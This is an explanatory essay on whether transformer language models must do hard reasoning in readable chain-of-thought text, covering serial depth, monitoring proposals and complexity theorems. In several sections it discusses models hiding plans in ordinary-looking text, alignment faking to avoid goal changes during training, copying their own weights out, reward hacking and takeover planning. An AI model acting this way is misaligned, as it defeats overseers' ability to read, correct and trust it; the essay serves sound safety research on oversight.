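# Whether capable language models must do their hard thinking in readable text

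## What a language model computes between one word and the next

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes the words so far and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. A program picks one piece according to those probabilities, and the network runs again on the lengthened text. Nearly all chat assistants, coding agents and "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, produce their output this way. Most large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

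A transformer can do only a fixed number of sequential operations before it emits each piece of text. Around 2022 and 2023, several AI safety researchers concluded from this that a model cannot do long, difficult reasoning without writing down intermediate results and reading them back. If they were right, people could look for harmful plans by reading those results too.

### Tokens, states and layers

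A transformer works on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or a piece of one. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) illustrates the choice of unit with the sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which is 36 characters or 7 words long. Using characters makes sequences very long, while using whole words requires a huge vocabulary and leaves the model unable to handle new words. Developers therefore use common fragments such as "ing" and "pre", and give very common words their own tokens. The original English-to-German transformer had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, and vocabularies of 100,000 or more are now common.

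The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then adds a second vector that marks the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the internal state at that position. In the original transformer, each state was 512 numbers long. Every token has its own state, so a text of 4,000 tokens has 4,000 states.

The states then pass through a stack of layers. The original design had six in the half that generates text, and OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 96. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) proposed viewing the state as a shared channel, and much other work, including *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), has adopted this view. Each part of a layer takes the current state, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Because results are added to the state, what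 layer 3 adds can still affect layer 40 directly.

Each layer has two main parts. A small network processes each position separately, and attention brings in information from elsewhere in the text. Attention is the only part of a standard transformer that moves information from one position to another, and *Sightline* (2026) bases its theory on this fact.

Attention works as follows. From the state it is updating, the layer computes a vector called a query, q. From the state at each position j that it may draw on, it computes a key, kⱼ, and a value, vⱼ. The better the query matches a key, the more weight that position gets:

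αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The output is Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, a weighted average of the values. For example, in "Maria lost her keys", the state at "her" might give most of its weight to "Maria". The model learns how to form queries, keys and values during training. A layer runs several of these calculations at once (eight in the original transformer).

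### Why influence runs only upward and forward

During training, a model learns to predict the next token at every position of a text simultaneously. It would learn nothing if it had access to the answer, so Vaswani and colleagues added a mask that sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. Each state can therefore draw only on its own position and earlier ones.

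There is a second restriction, and the argument about readable reasoning hangs on it. Attention in a given layer works from the states that the layer below has finished. Write h(i, ℓ) for the state at position i after layer ℓ. Then

h(i, ℓ) depends only on h(1, ℓ−1), h(2, ℓ−1), …, h(i, ℓ−1).

The formal definition in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) has this form. Each link in a chain of influence through the model climbs one layer and either stays at the same position in the text or moves to a later one. If the layers are stacked upward and the text runs to the right, the paths go only "up" or "right", as Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) describe them in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. In a 100-layer model, a chain reaches the top after 100 links and can continue only through an output token.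 One run of the text through all the layers is called a forward pass.

Each pass can use the internal results of earlier passes as well as the words. When a 100-layer model works on token 51, attention in layer 30 can draw on everything that layer 29 computed at tokens 1 to 50, as vectors that are far richer than the words themselves. But this doesn't lengthen the chain of computation, because what comes out of layer 29 at an earlier token enters layer 30 at token 51 and then has 70 layers left, the same number as if it had stayed at the earlier token.

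Suppose a 100-layer model is calculating 17 × 24. It has worked out 17 × 20 = 340 by layer 60, and the work that depends on the 340 takes another 60 layers. (These figures are invented, and a large model may well manage this calculation in one pass.) If the model doesn't write out the 340, only 40 layers are left to use it, at this position and at every later one. If the model emits "340", the token is added to the text, the lookup table turns it into a new starting state, and the next pass can use it from layer 1, with all 100 layers available. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) state the general rule in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*: written text is the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones.

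A token carries far less information than a model's internal state. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* ("neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a model's internal numbers) calculates that a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as a single number inside the model. One model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse has a state of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 32,768 bits, nearly 2,000 times as much as a token. To run what it has found through all its layers again, a model must first compress it into one or more words.

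This restriction comes from the design that makes transformers efficient to train, and nobody imposed it for safety. Recurrent neural networks, which briefly dominated before transformers according to *Transformers*, a chapter of MIT course notes, process a text one item at a time and carry a running state from each item to the next. A text of n words therefore takes n sequential steps, in training as well as in use. Vaswani and colleagues wanted to avoid this because it prevents a computer from working on all parts of a training text at once. An attention layer connects every position with every earlier one in a constant number of sequential operations, however long the text. That training advantage is a reason to expect the restriction to last, though engineers can also be expected to look for ways around it. Some already mix in layers that keep a running state, and the counts below do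 not carry over unchanged to such hybrids.

### Total work and work in sequence

A thousand people can address a thousand envelopes in the time it takes one person to address one. Extra people hardly help in a treasure hunt with a thousand clues, each giving the hiding place of the next, because nobody can look for clue 500 before somebody has read clue 499. Addressing the envelopes is parallel work, while the treasure hunt consists of a thousand serial steps, operations that cannot begin until an earlier one has finished.

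When a 100-layer transformer reads a 4,000-token text, it applies a layer to a position 400,000 times before it emits anything. The longest chain of dependent steps is still only 100, because the model processes all the positions in parallel. If the same model writes 4,000 tokens after a short prompt, it does about the same amount of computation, but each token can depend on the one before it. A chain of influence can climb 100 layers, leave as a token, enter again at the bottom and climb another 100. It can therefore be up to 100 × 4,000 = 400,000 layer-steps long, which is 4,000 times the maximum for reading.

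That last figure is an upper limit, and *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, an essay that relies on this multiplication, calls it an overestimate. Most of the tokens a model writes carry no information that its reasoning needs, because much of any sentence is grammar and filler, and an easily predicted word gives the lower layers no new information. If one token in ten helps, as the essay supposes, 4,000 tokens give 400 times the serial steps of a single pass, or 40,000 steps in the example. One in ten is an illustration, not a measurement, but the conclusion depends little on it, since one in a hundred would still give a fortyfold gain.

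In the extreme case, a model writes tokens with no content, such as a row of dots, before it answers. The dots carry nothing from the top layer back to the bottom, so the longest useful chain of steps is still the number of layers. They may still help, because each dot adds positions where the model can work in parallel, as the forum discussion *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* points out. A step that would otherwise take more than three layers might then fit into three, which leaves more layers for later steps. The model could therefore solve some heavily serial problems that it failed before, even though the longest possible chain is unchanged.

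A layer-step is also only a rough unit of reasoning, since one layer can do many things in parallel and a single inference may take several layers. People disagree about what counts as a layer, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a measure from the theory of circuits instead. For ordinary transformers, that measure closely tracks the layer count. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, a proposal for tracking this quantity from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, finds that the depth of openly released models has not grown much in recent years. Developers have instead lengthened the sequence of computation by having models write more.

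### Written steps and who judges them

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before its answer and then reads back as input. At first, users obtained it by prompting a model to think out loud. Developers now train reasoning models to write at length before they act or reply. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to working memory, where a person keeps an intermediate result while using it to work out the next one. This is a stronger claim than calling it an explanation, because a person can explain a decision afterwards and get the reasons wrong, whereas a result must exist before a later step can use it.

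Developers can train a model on such work in two ways. Outcome supervision rewards the model if its answer is right, whatever text came before it. Step supervision, also called process-based supervision, judges the steps of the work. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 20 is 350, that 17 × 4 is 58, and that the total is 408. The total is correct because the two errors cancel. Outcome supervision would give the model full marks, while step supervision would mark it down for both products. A person or a program can also monitor the chain of thought, flagging what looks dangerous, without necessarily using the results to train the model.

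The difference between judging results and judging steps is larger for harmful behaviour than for arithmetic. Someone who judges only results may not recognise harm until the damage is done, and a capable system might produce good results until it does something harmful. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a model that copies its own weights (the learned numbers that make it up) out of a company's computers without anyone noticing. They expect this to take planning, although they leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They also say the architecture guarantees only that, on a task that needs a long enough sequence of steps, some information the model uses must pass through tokens. A person may not be able to understand those tokens, and they may not include the incriminating part of the plan.

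If both of those conditions also hold, the supervisor is in an unusually good position. The system has to write out its plan before it can act on it, and it uses the plan in that written form, so the supervisor can judge the system's thinking by judging the written steps.

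## The argument as it was stated in 2022 and 2023

Whether a supervisor really is in that position depends on four premises:

1. The depth premise: one forward pass allows only a small, fixed number of serial steps.
2. The difficulty premise: hard tasks, dangerous planning among them, need more serial steps than one pass allows.
3. The text premise: written tokens are the only competitive way to carry reasoning from one pass to the next.
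4. The readability premise: those tokens mean to a human reader what they mean to the model.

If all four hold, step supervision works on hard tasks.

If a plan takes 5,000 serial steps to find and the model has 100 layers, the depth and difficulty premises together imply that the model needs at least 50 passes through its layers to find it. The text premise adds that only written tokens can carry the reasoning from the last layer back to the first, so at least 49 tokens must contain something the plan depends on. Feeding the model's internal state directly back into layer 1 would make the text premise false but leave the depth and difficulty premises true. The supervisor also needs the readability premise. Without it, the model would still have to write those tokens, but a person might learn nothing from them.

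The premises call for different kinds of evidence. The depth premise is a fact about the transformer's design, and theorists have since proved exact versions of it. The difficulty premise depends on both the task and the model, so it can stop being true if someone builds a deeper model or if a model finds a way to reach the same plan in fewer steps. The text premise is partly a forecast of what companies will find worth building, because it includes the word "competitive". The readability premise concerns how training changes a model's use of language, so it might hold for one model but not its successor.

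In 2022 and 2023, some people who made this argument hoped to design models that would reason in readable text, while others expected the architecture to make models reason that way.

### Open reasoning by design

The conclusion about supervision came before the argument from limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), part of *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, makes the case for judging steps without appealing to any such limit. Ought was building Elicit, an AI research assistant, and had literature reviews in mind. Someone who wants to know whether iron supplements will help can search for papers, discard any that are not randomised trials or have glaring flaws, and combine the rest. A reader can trust the answer because each step makes sense. Ought compared this to engineers' trust in the James Webb Space Telescope, which rested on a well-understood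 plan and modules because there was no record of similar launches to go by.

Ought gave two reasons for preferring such systems. First, a person can judge the reasoning behind a 30-year forecast today, but nobody can score the forecast in time to train a model on the result. Second, a capable enough system that learns from measured results will eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do what people wanted.

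Ought also warned in the essay that a system's parts can look meaningful without being so. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has a component that resembles a model of the world. But its designers optimised all the components together for reward, so that component need not represent anything a person would recognise. Ought expected the same pressure everywhere, because training a system end to end can nearly always improve it on any single metric, and the parts then lose their separate meanings. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had begun with structured systems and abandoned them for this reason. Ought wanted to resist this pressure by limiting how much computation happens inside a black box and how much unreadable information passes between the parts. Those limits resemble the depth and text premises, except that here a designer has to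 impose them and accept their drawbacks. One reader of the essay doubted that the limits were worth the drawbacks, and thought that people's limited time for supervision might be better used to specify outcomes.

In *Externalized reasoning oversight* (August 2022), Tamera Lanham applied a similar idea to language models, proposing to make them think out loud and to supervise them through what they wrote. Prompting models to work step by step had just raised the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to 50.3%. For her proposal to work, the reasoning had to be "authentic". She admitted that this notion was still vague, but it meant that the text had to be complete, straightforward and causally responsible for the answer.

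A model asked for 17 × 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then answer 408. Its text is complete if no important step is missing. It is straightforward if "340" means 340 and carries no second message. It is causally responsible if the model gets its answer from those lines, in which case changing the 340 to 350 should change the answer to 418.

Lanham wanted tests for these properties and models that would pass them. She suggested building models with fewer layers, which could do less thinking silently and would have to rely more on writing. This applies the depth premise to model design, though she noted that it helps only if the writing makes up for the lost layers. She also suggested training a second network to guess the answer from the model's internal state midway through its reasoning, and training the model to make those guesses fail. She kept her ideas for tests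 in a separate document that took a small manual step to reach, so that they would not end up in future training data.

A year later, Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested the causal demand in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, for instance by altering a chain of thought and checking whether the answer changed. Lanham's demands also correspond closely to the failures that *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) set out to detect. A model that picks an answer and then invents reasons for it breaks the causal demand. A model that hides information inside ordinary-looking steps breaks the demand that reasoning be straightforward, and one that moves its reasoning out of the text altogether breaks the demand that it be complete.

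### Roger's case that openness comes free

Fabien Roger, who later co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' paper, thought that much of this engineering might be unnecessary. His *By Default, GPTs Think In Plain Sight* (2022) concerns models that learn only by predicting human text, and that match people on text tasks when they write out their reasoning. People hardly ever write chains of thought that other people cannot decipher, so such a model does not learn from them how to hide its own. To hide a plan, it would have to work out why hiding is useful and then devise a code. Both take many serial steps, so the model would have to do them in writing that people could read, because it would not yet have a code.

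Roger expected models of this kind to become useful for safety research, with the help of written reasoning, before they could do any of that silently. People could then use them and restart any run in which a suspicious thought appeared. He did not extend this argument to models that developers further train with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people rate highly, because a model might gradually develop a code under such rewards without ever planning to.

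*The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications* (2023) put the case more carefully, as three hypotheses about the first AGIs (artificial general intelligences, by which Roger meant systems able to automate all cognitive tasks):

- They will have large language models at their core.
- A single forward pass of those models will not be enough to find an effective plan to defeat humanity.
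- The models will solve complex tasks by writing English text.

Roger gave the three together a probability of about 20%, assuming AGI arrives before 2030, so even their main proponent thought at least one was probably false. The single-pass hypothesis combines the depth and difficulty premises, and the one about English is close to the text premise. None of the three covers the readability premise. Roger used "English" to mean any language in which people have written a great deal, and he allowed that further training might pack it with information that people cannot read. For that reason he chose the word "translucent" rather than "transparent" and warned that such systems would not be safe by default.

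His version of the depth premise came with a number: the models inside the first AGIs would have fewer than 2,000 layers. He started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 80 layers and 70 billion parameters (learned numbers), and assumed that the best number of layers grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.3. The largest training run he considered, at about 10³³ operations, would suit a model with 3,000 trillion parameters. This gives

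80 × (3,000 trillion / 70 billion)^0.3 ≈ 80 × 24.5 ≈ 1,960 layers.

The exponent is uncertain. Roger estimated 1,820 layers from Google's PaLM models alone and 1,270 from a fit across several families of models. He called the extrapolation highly speculative, but he needed only an upper limit, and both estimates were far above GPT-3's 96 layers.

Roger had much weaker support for the other half of the comparison, the claim that a plan to defeat humanity takes more than 2,000 serial steps. His main reason was that 2,000 did not feel like enough, and he backed this up with a rough comparison to the speed of neurons. He also gave an example of reasoning that he expected to be too long for one pass. A model works out that it is probably in training, that it should score well for now so that training doesn't change its goals, that scoring well requires a certain action, and that the action requires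 a certain next token. The ceiling of 2,000 doesn't settle whether these roughly four inferences fit into one pass, because that depends on how many layers each of them takes.

Roger also had to rule out the possibility that training had already stored a plan in the model's weights, or a rule of thumb that amounts to one, because the model would then have no need to search for it. He thought this unlikely. A takeover would require a particular combination of acts, such as hacking millions of devices at once, and training gives no reward for carrying out the first 1% of such a plan, so a model could hardly find the rest by chance.

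### Why text would not lose to something faster

A token carries little information, so an obvious worry about the text premise is that developers will replace tokens with a channel that carries more. Roger thought this limit was partly a strength, because choosing a token makes the model keep the crucial result, drop the noise and commit to one line of reasoning. He also argued that text is easier for a model to learn to use. A model that reads back its own English is reading the kind of text it was trained on, so it has to learn almost nothing new to use that text as memory. To use a wider internal channel, it would have to build new circuits from scratch, and it would seldom be rewarded for them, because the benefit appears only when thousands of steps of reasoning have succeeded.

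The argument from cost seems the better of the two, but it depends on how much reinforcement learning developers can afford. Roger acknowledged that, with enough computing power, rewards might produce a language far more efficient than English or remove the need for a written scratchpad. Developers have since moved toward heavier use of reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues write that the training of reasoning models relies heavily on rewards for outcomes, which put no direct pressure on a model to stay legible. Even so, they found in 2025 that habits learned from human text kept models writing much as people do.

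Roger listed other ways the argument could be wrong. Agents trained only by reinforcement learning might overtake language models. Engineers might find designs with more internal serial steps, or learn to train transformers with many times more layers. A few thousand steps might be enough for a network that uses them better than a brain does. Or a takeover might need no advanced planning, because a system extremely good at hacking could perhaps succeed by following the clichés that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, used in its science fiction about AI. The difficulty premise would then fail for takeover, the danger that makes it interesting, even if it held for mathematics.

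### What Roger gave up from Lanham's demands

If the difficulty premise is true, a supervisor can ask for less than Lanham did. Roger kept her demand for straightforward text but dropped completeness and causal responsibility. He thought requiring completeness would make a model much worse at many tasks, because it would have to spell out what it can do in one pass. He also thought completeness was ill-defined, because nobody had settled what counts as a step. Causal responsibility, in his view, would be hard to secure in a model that learns from human writing, which is full of wrong justifications.

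He saw little danger in doing without them. On easy tasks, he argued, a model may skip steps or make up reasons, which will set off some false alarms, but on an extremely hard task it is "computationally incapable of skipping all relevant steps". Doing without the tests saves considerable work, but the argument then depends entirely on the premise that a dangerous plan is extremely hard to work out. Lanham's tests, if they worked, would show whether a given model's text could be trusted on a given task, without any assumption about how many steps a dangerous plan requires.

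Roger also worked out how good the supervision would have to be. Suppose a system starts by producing one deceptive plan an hour, and the monitor misses one plan in a million. Over ten years the system produces about 87,600 plans, and the chance that the monitor misses at least one is about 8%. If developers train the system on every plan they catch, and each correction lengthens the gap before the next plan by 1%, the system produces fewer than 700 plans in the same period. Roger put the chance of a miss in that case at 0.06%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from correcting the system, which assumes that correction makes it plot less. If it instead learns to write its plots less plainly, the monitor will miss more than one in a million.

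### Early objections

One of the sharpest criticisms came from a commenter on these essays, who described a "legibility penalty" that arises because many decisions are easier to make than to explain. An experienced doctor may see at a glance that a patient is seriously ill but struggle to give the reasons. A system that had to put every such judgement into words would lose to one that did not, which counts directly against the word "competitive" in the text premise. The commenter thought the penalty was small in mathematics and programming. Another reader took some hope from that exception, since so much of the economy already runs on written remote work. This reader accepted that having to explain itself in English would cripple a fusion reactor's controller, but thought the first systems to transform the economy might do other kinds of work.

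A later commenter used chess endgames as an extreme case. Computers have tabulated perfect play for positions with few pieces, and for many of those positions no short explanation of the right move exists. "Get the rook into play" is true but far too vague to identify the move. The commenter concluded that one can have any two of three things: superhuman ability, a record of how the system really reached its decision, and a record that people can understand. This seems right for endgames, though it is less clear how much of science or strategy resembles them. Another participant was content to give up superhuman ability for now, because a readable human-level system could already do a great deal of safety research.

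One objection to the readability premise came from experiments. Researchers had used an automatic method to find worked examples that could be put in a prompt to guide a model's step-by-step reasoning. One example involved a car that covers a distance in 20 hours at 60 km/h and must speed up to cover it in 10. The correct increase is 60 km/h, but the example gave 300 km/h, on the grounds that the car must go six times as fast, at 360 km/h. A prompt that included such nonsense could still outperform some prompts that people had written carefully, so the text was evidently helping the model in some way other than by being correct. Roger replied that text a model reads differs from text it writes. He had not seen models produce absurd reasoning that still helped them, and he expected that they could write something useful to themselves only by writing what people find useful.

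One critic accepted that the reasoning might be entirely visible but still rejected the conclusion. The critic guessed that when people have driven species to extinction, they have nearly always done so unintentionally, by changing the species' environment for some other purpose. An AI that builds industry on a vast scale might likewise destroy humanity as a side effect, and its chain of thought would show no harmful intent because it never considered people. The supervisor would have to foresee the consequences of a very complicated plan unaided. Lanham answered that her proposal was aimed at reasoning people would disapprove of, such as a model's plans to deceive them or gain power, and that other dangers would remain even if it succeeded. Her reply is fair, and it narrows the conclusion to the claim that step supervision gives people access to the reasoning, which they must still be able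 to judge.

### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues restated the case in July 2025, after reasoning models had made long chains of thought routine. They gave two reasons why a chain of thought might reveal a plan. The model may be unable to do the task without writing, which they call the necessity to think out loud, or it may be able to do the task silently but have a propensity to write anyway.

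Much of the encouraging evidence doesn't show whether models reason in text out of necessity or habit. Models caught cheating on their tasks have written "Let's hack" before doing it. This helps a monitor, but a model doesn't need to write "Let's hack" in order to cheat, and the paper leaves open how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on necessity and how much on habit. The habit could change if developers penalised long chains of thought and the model learned to leave out the telling steps, or if it learned that somebody reads its reasoning and began to reveal less. On a task that requires written reasoning, the model would still have to write, though it might disguise what it writes. Only evidence of necessity therefore supports the claim that a model *must* reason in text.

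The distinction matters most when a monitor finds nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in ten is plotting something, and that a plotting model writes its plot down 70% of the time out of habit. A chain of thought that shows no plot then lowers the probability of one from 10% to about 3%. If the model had to write the plot down in words the monitor would understand, the same text would lower the probability to nearly zero. The 70% is also the less trustworthy figure, because people can measure it only on models they catch, and it may be lower for a model with a reason to hide. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task does not require thinking out loud, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but gives no strong evidence of safety.

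They sum up the case from necessity as the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand it. "By default" means that readability is a tendency, which no architecture guarantees. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, explained that a task is sufficiently difficult if the model could not complete it without a chain of thought. This makes the "must" true of any transformer almost by definition, so the substantive question is which tasks qualify. Korbak also said in the talk that models must use a *legible* chain of thought, but necessity alone does not show that the chain of thought has to be legible.

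The recommendation changed too. Ought and Lanham wanted people to judge the steps and, at least in some cases, to train the model on the verdict, although Lanham warned that this could teach it to obscure its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues mainly want people to read the steps, and they say that training directly on them could make them less informative. They don't rule out such training, because shaping how a model reasons might improve its behaviour enough to outweigh the loss of visibility. They also expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models become able to do more complex reasoning internally.

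## What is proved about transformers with and without written steps

Theorists have proved limits on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass, and they have shown that written steps remove many of those limits. These theorems strongly support the depth premise. They support the difficulty premise much less, because they concern inputs that grow without bound, while a real model has a fixed size and reads texts of limited length.

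### Circuits and five classes of problem

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates. Each gate computes one bit from its inputs, and the last gate gives the answer. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if any of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how many steps must happen one after another. If every gate takes one unit of time and gates run in parallel whenever they can, the circuit takes time equal to its depth.

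The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that theorists prefer to compare transformers with circuits, rather than use the older ranking of languages by their grammars, because a transformer, like a shallow circuit, computes in a fixed number of parallel steps.

A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a problem such as sorting n numbers needs a family of circuits, one for each n. Theorists ask how the size and depth must grow with n. They usually allow the size to be polynomial, meaning at most some fixed power of n, such as n³. A complexity class is the set of all problems that machines within certain limits can solve. Five classes matter here, and each contains the ones above it.

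| Class | What it allows | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Circuits of polynomial size and constant depth, with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC⁰ | The same, with MAJORITY gates | Multiplying, dividing or sorting numbers |
| NC¹ | Circuits of polynomial size whose depth grows like log n, with gates that take at most two inputs | Composing a long list of permutations of five objects |
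| L | Ordinary programs whose working memory grows like log n | Deciding whether a network of two-way roads connects two towns |
| P | Ordinary programs whose running time is polynomial in n | Working out the output of any given circuit |

Mathematicians have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰, because no AC⁰ family can tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Nobody has proved that any of the later classes is larger than the one before it. TC⁰ could still equal P, though hardly anyone believes it does.

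### One forward pass is a shallow circuit

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it has a fixed number of layers and stores each internal number in about log n bits, where n is the number of tokens it reads. That many bits are enough to record a position in the text, since 16 bits can distinguish 65,536 positions. Each layer takes weighted averages over at most n positions and applies small functions to the results, and a threshold circuit can do that in a constant number of levels, however large n is. A hundred layers need a hundred times as many levels, but that number still doesn't grow with n.

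Their circuits are also uniform, meaning that a single program with very little memory can write out the right circuit for every input length n. Without this condition, a family of circuits could solve problems that no computer can, because the circuit chosen for each length could have the answers built in.

If TC⁰ is smaller than P, one pass cannot handle every instance of the hardest problems in P. One of these is Horn satisfiability, which asks whether a set of facts and rules of the form "if A and B, then C" is consistent. But *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) lists multiplication among the problems in TC⁰, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that a model must write out the steps to compute 17 × 24, or even the product of two very long numbers.

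Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit. If they are right, engineers cannot remove the limit without giving up some of the transformer's advantage in training.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied the limit to two kinds of school mathematics, evaluating expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. To keep every number within a single token, they did all the arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. They proved that, if TC⁰ differs from NC¹, then for any depth and any polynomial limit on the model's width, there is some problem size at which no transformer within those limits answers every instance correctly. The obstacle is that some results must be calculated before others, rather than the amount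 of calculation, since a wide model can do a great deal of it.

Real models store numbers in a fixed number of bits, however long the text is. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a tighter limit for such models: if the model rounds after every addition, as real hardware does, one pass stays within AC⁰. This means that on long enough inputs, the model cannot tell in one pass whether a count is odd or even. They also point out that the number format of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, contains no number between 256 and 258, so the model cannot spread its attention exactly evenly over 257 tokens.

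### What written steps add

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how the limit moves as a model writes more. Let t(n) be the number of tokens it may write before answering an input of n tokens, and let CoT(t(n)) be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve in this way. They proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

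TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can solve in about t(n) steps, and SPACE(t(n) + log n) is the set it can solve with about t(n) + log n units of memory. The left half means that t written tokens are enough to imitate t steps of an ordinary computer. The right half holds because a program that simulates the model only has to store the tokens and can recompute the internal states as needed. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that an ordinary computer can do whatever the model does in about t(n)² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

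With about log n written steps, the model can solve only problems in L, and Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete problem on which so few steps would help. With about n steps, it can recognise every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check while reading from left to right. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for that many steps would probably take too much computation to be practical.

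The upper limits hold for standard transformers. The constructions that show what a model *can* do assume a somewhat idealised transformer, in which attention divides its weight exactly evenly among the positions it selects, a mask hides each position's own state from its attention, and the step that rescales each state is slightly more flexible than usual.

Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a construction that is easier to follow. The T gates of any circuit can be numbered so that each gate comes after the ones that feed it. A transformer of constant depth can then write the gates' outputs in that order, one token per gate. At each step, attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs, and a small network computes the output. Each written value re-enters the model at layer 1, even if it took a long chain of gates to compute, so T written steps can carry out any circuit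 of size T, regardless of its depth. Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use one for all lengths, which is closer to how people use real models.

Li and colleagues also explain why a very short chain adds so little in theory. Ten written tokens that can each be 0 or 1 can form only 1,024 sequences. A circuit can try all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. In general, log n tokens from a fixed vocabulary can form only polynomially many sequences, so a constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can check them all. This argument matters little for a real model with a vocabulary of 100,000, because ten tokens can then form 10⁵⁰ sequences, too many for any machine to try, and writing them gives the model ten more passes through its layers.

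Feng and colleagues constructed transformers that solve the two school tasks. One with five layers can evaluate bracketed expressions of any length, and one with four layers can solve the equations, if each writes out its working in ordinary mathematical notation. Neither model needs more width as the problems grow. The result shows that readable working is sufficient for these tasks, but it does not show that it is necessary.

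They also trained small models on these two tasks and two others, with a million examples per dataset. Three-layer models that wrote out their steps were almost always right, even on systems of five equations, where the steps take up about 500 tokens. Models with three to five layers that had to answer without writing steps mostly scored below 60%.

### A thousand permutations and a thousand squarings

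Suppose someone rearranges five cups on a table 1,024 times, and the task is to find their final order from a list of the rearrangements. The obvious method is to combine the first two rearrangements into one, combine the result with the third, and so on, which takes 1,023 sequential steps.

A group of people can do this much faster. Combining two neighbouring rearrangements always gives another rearrangement of five cups, and nobody needs to know how the cups stood beforehand. So 512 people can each combine one pair at the same time. 256 people then combine the resulting 512 rearrangements into 256, and after ten rounds one is left. The total work is still 512 + 256 + … + 1 = 1,023 combinations, but the longest chain of dependent steps is only 10.

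The treasure hunt described earlier has the same weakness if all thousand clues lie open on a table. In each round, helpers can combine every clue with the one it leads to, so that each clue points two places ahead, then four, then eight. They find the treasure in ten rounds. A model whose prompt contains the whole problem is often in this position.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that transformers can use such trees. For any machine with a fixed number of states, a transformer can work out what the machine does over T steps using a number of layers that grows only as log T and a width that depends on the number of states. The paper calls these solutions shortcuts. Some machines need even fewer layers. For example, two layers are enough to track a walker who moves left and right along a corridor with a wall at each end, however long the corridor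 is and however many moves the walker makes.

With four cups, some fixed number of layers is enough for lists of any length, but David Barrington proved in 1986 that the problem with five cups is as hard as any in NC¹. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no fixed number of layers can handle five-cup lists of every length, and the ten-level tree is close to the best a parallel machine can do.

Repeated squaring is a harder case. It involves squaring a number, keeping the remainder after division by some modulus, and repeating the process with the result. Starting from 3 with modulus 77, the results are 9, 4, 16, 25 and then 9 again. The values soon repeat because the modulus is small, and this repetition provides a shortcut. Cryptographers use moduli hundreds of digits long, for which the values take too long to repeat.

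Combining steps in a tree isn't known to speed up repeated squaring modulo a large number. Two squarings combine into "raise to the fourth power" and four into "raise to the sixteenth", but the only known general way to compute the result is to do the squarings one after another. Someone who knows the prime factors of the modulus can reduce the exponent first and finish quickly, so cryptographers use a modulus that is the product of two large secret primes. They conjecture that without the primes, n squarings take close to n sequential steps, even with polynomially many processors. Encryption designed to stay locked for a set time relies on this conjecture.

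1,024 rearrangements need about 10 levels, while 1,024 squarings seem to need about 1,024, even though both tasks look like a thousand steps in a row. The number of steps in a human solution therefore doesn't show how many serial steps a task requires. The difficulty premise depends on tasks that resemble squaring, and the fact that nobody has found a shortcut for a task doesn't prove that none exists.

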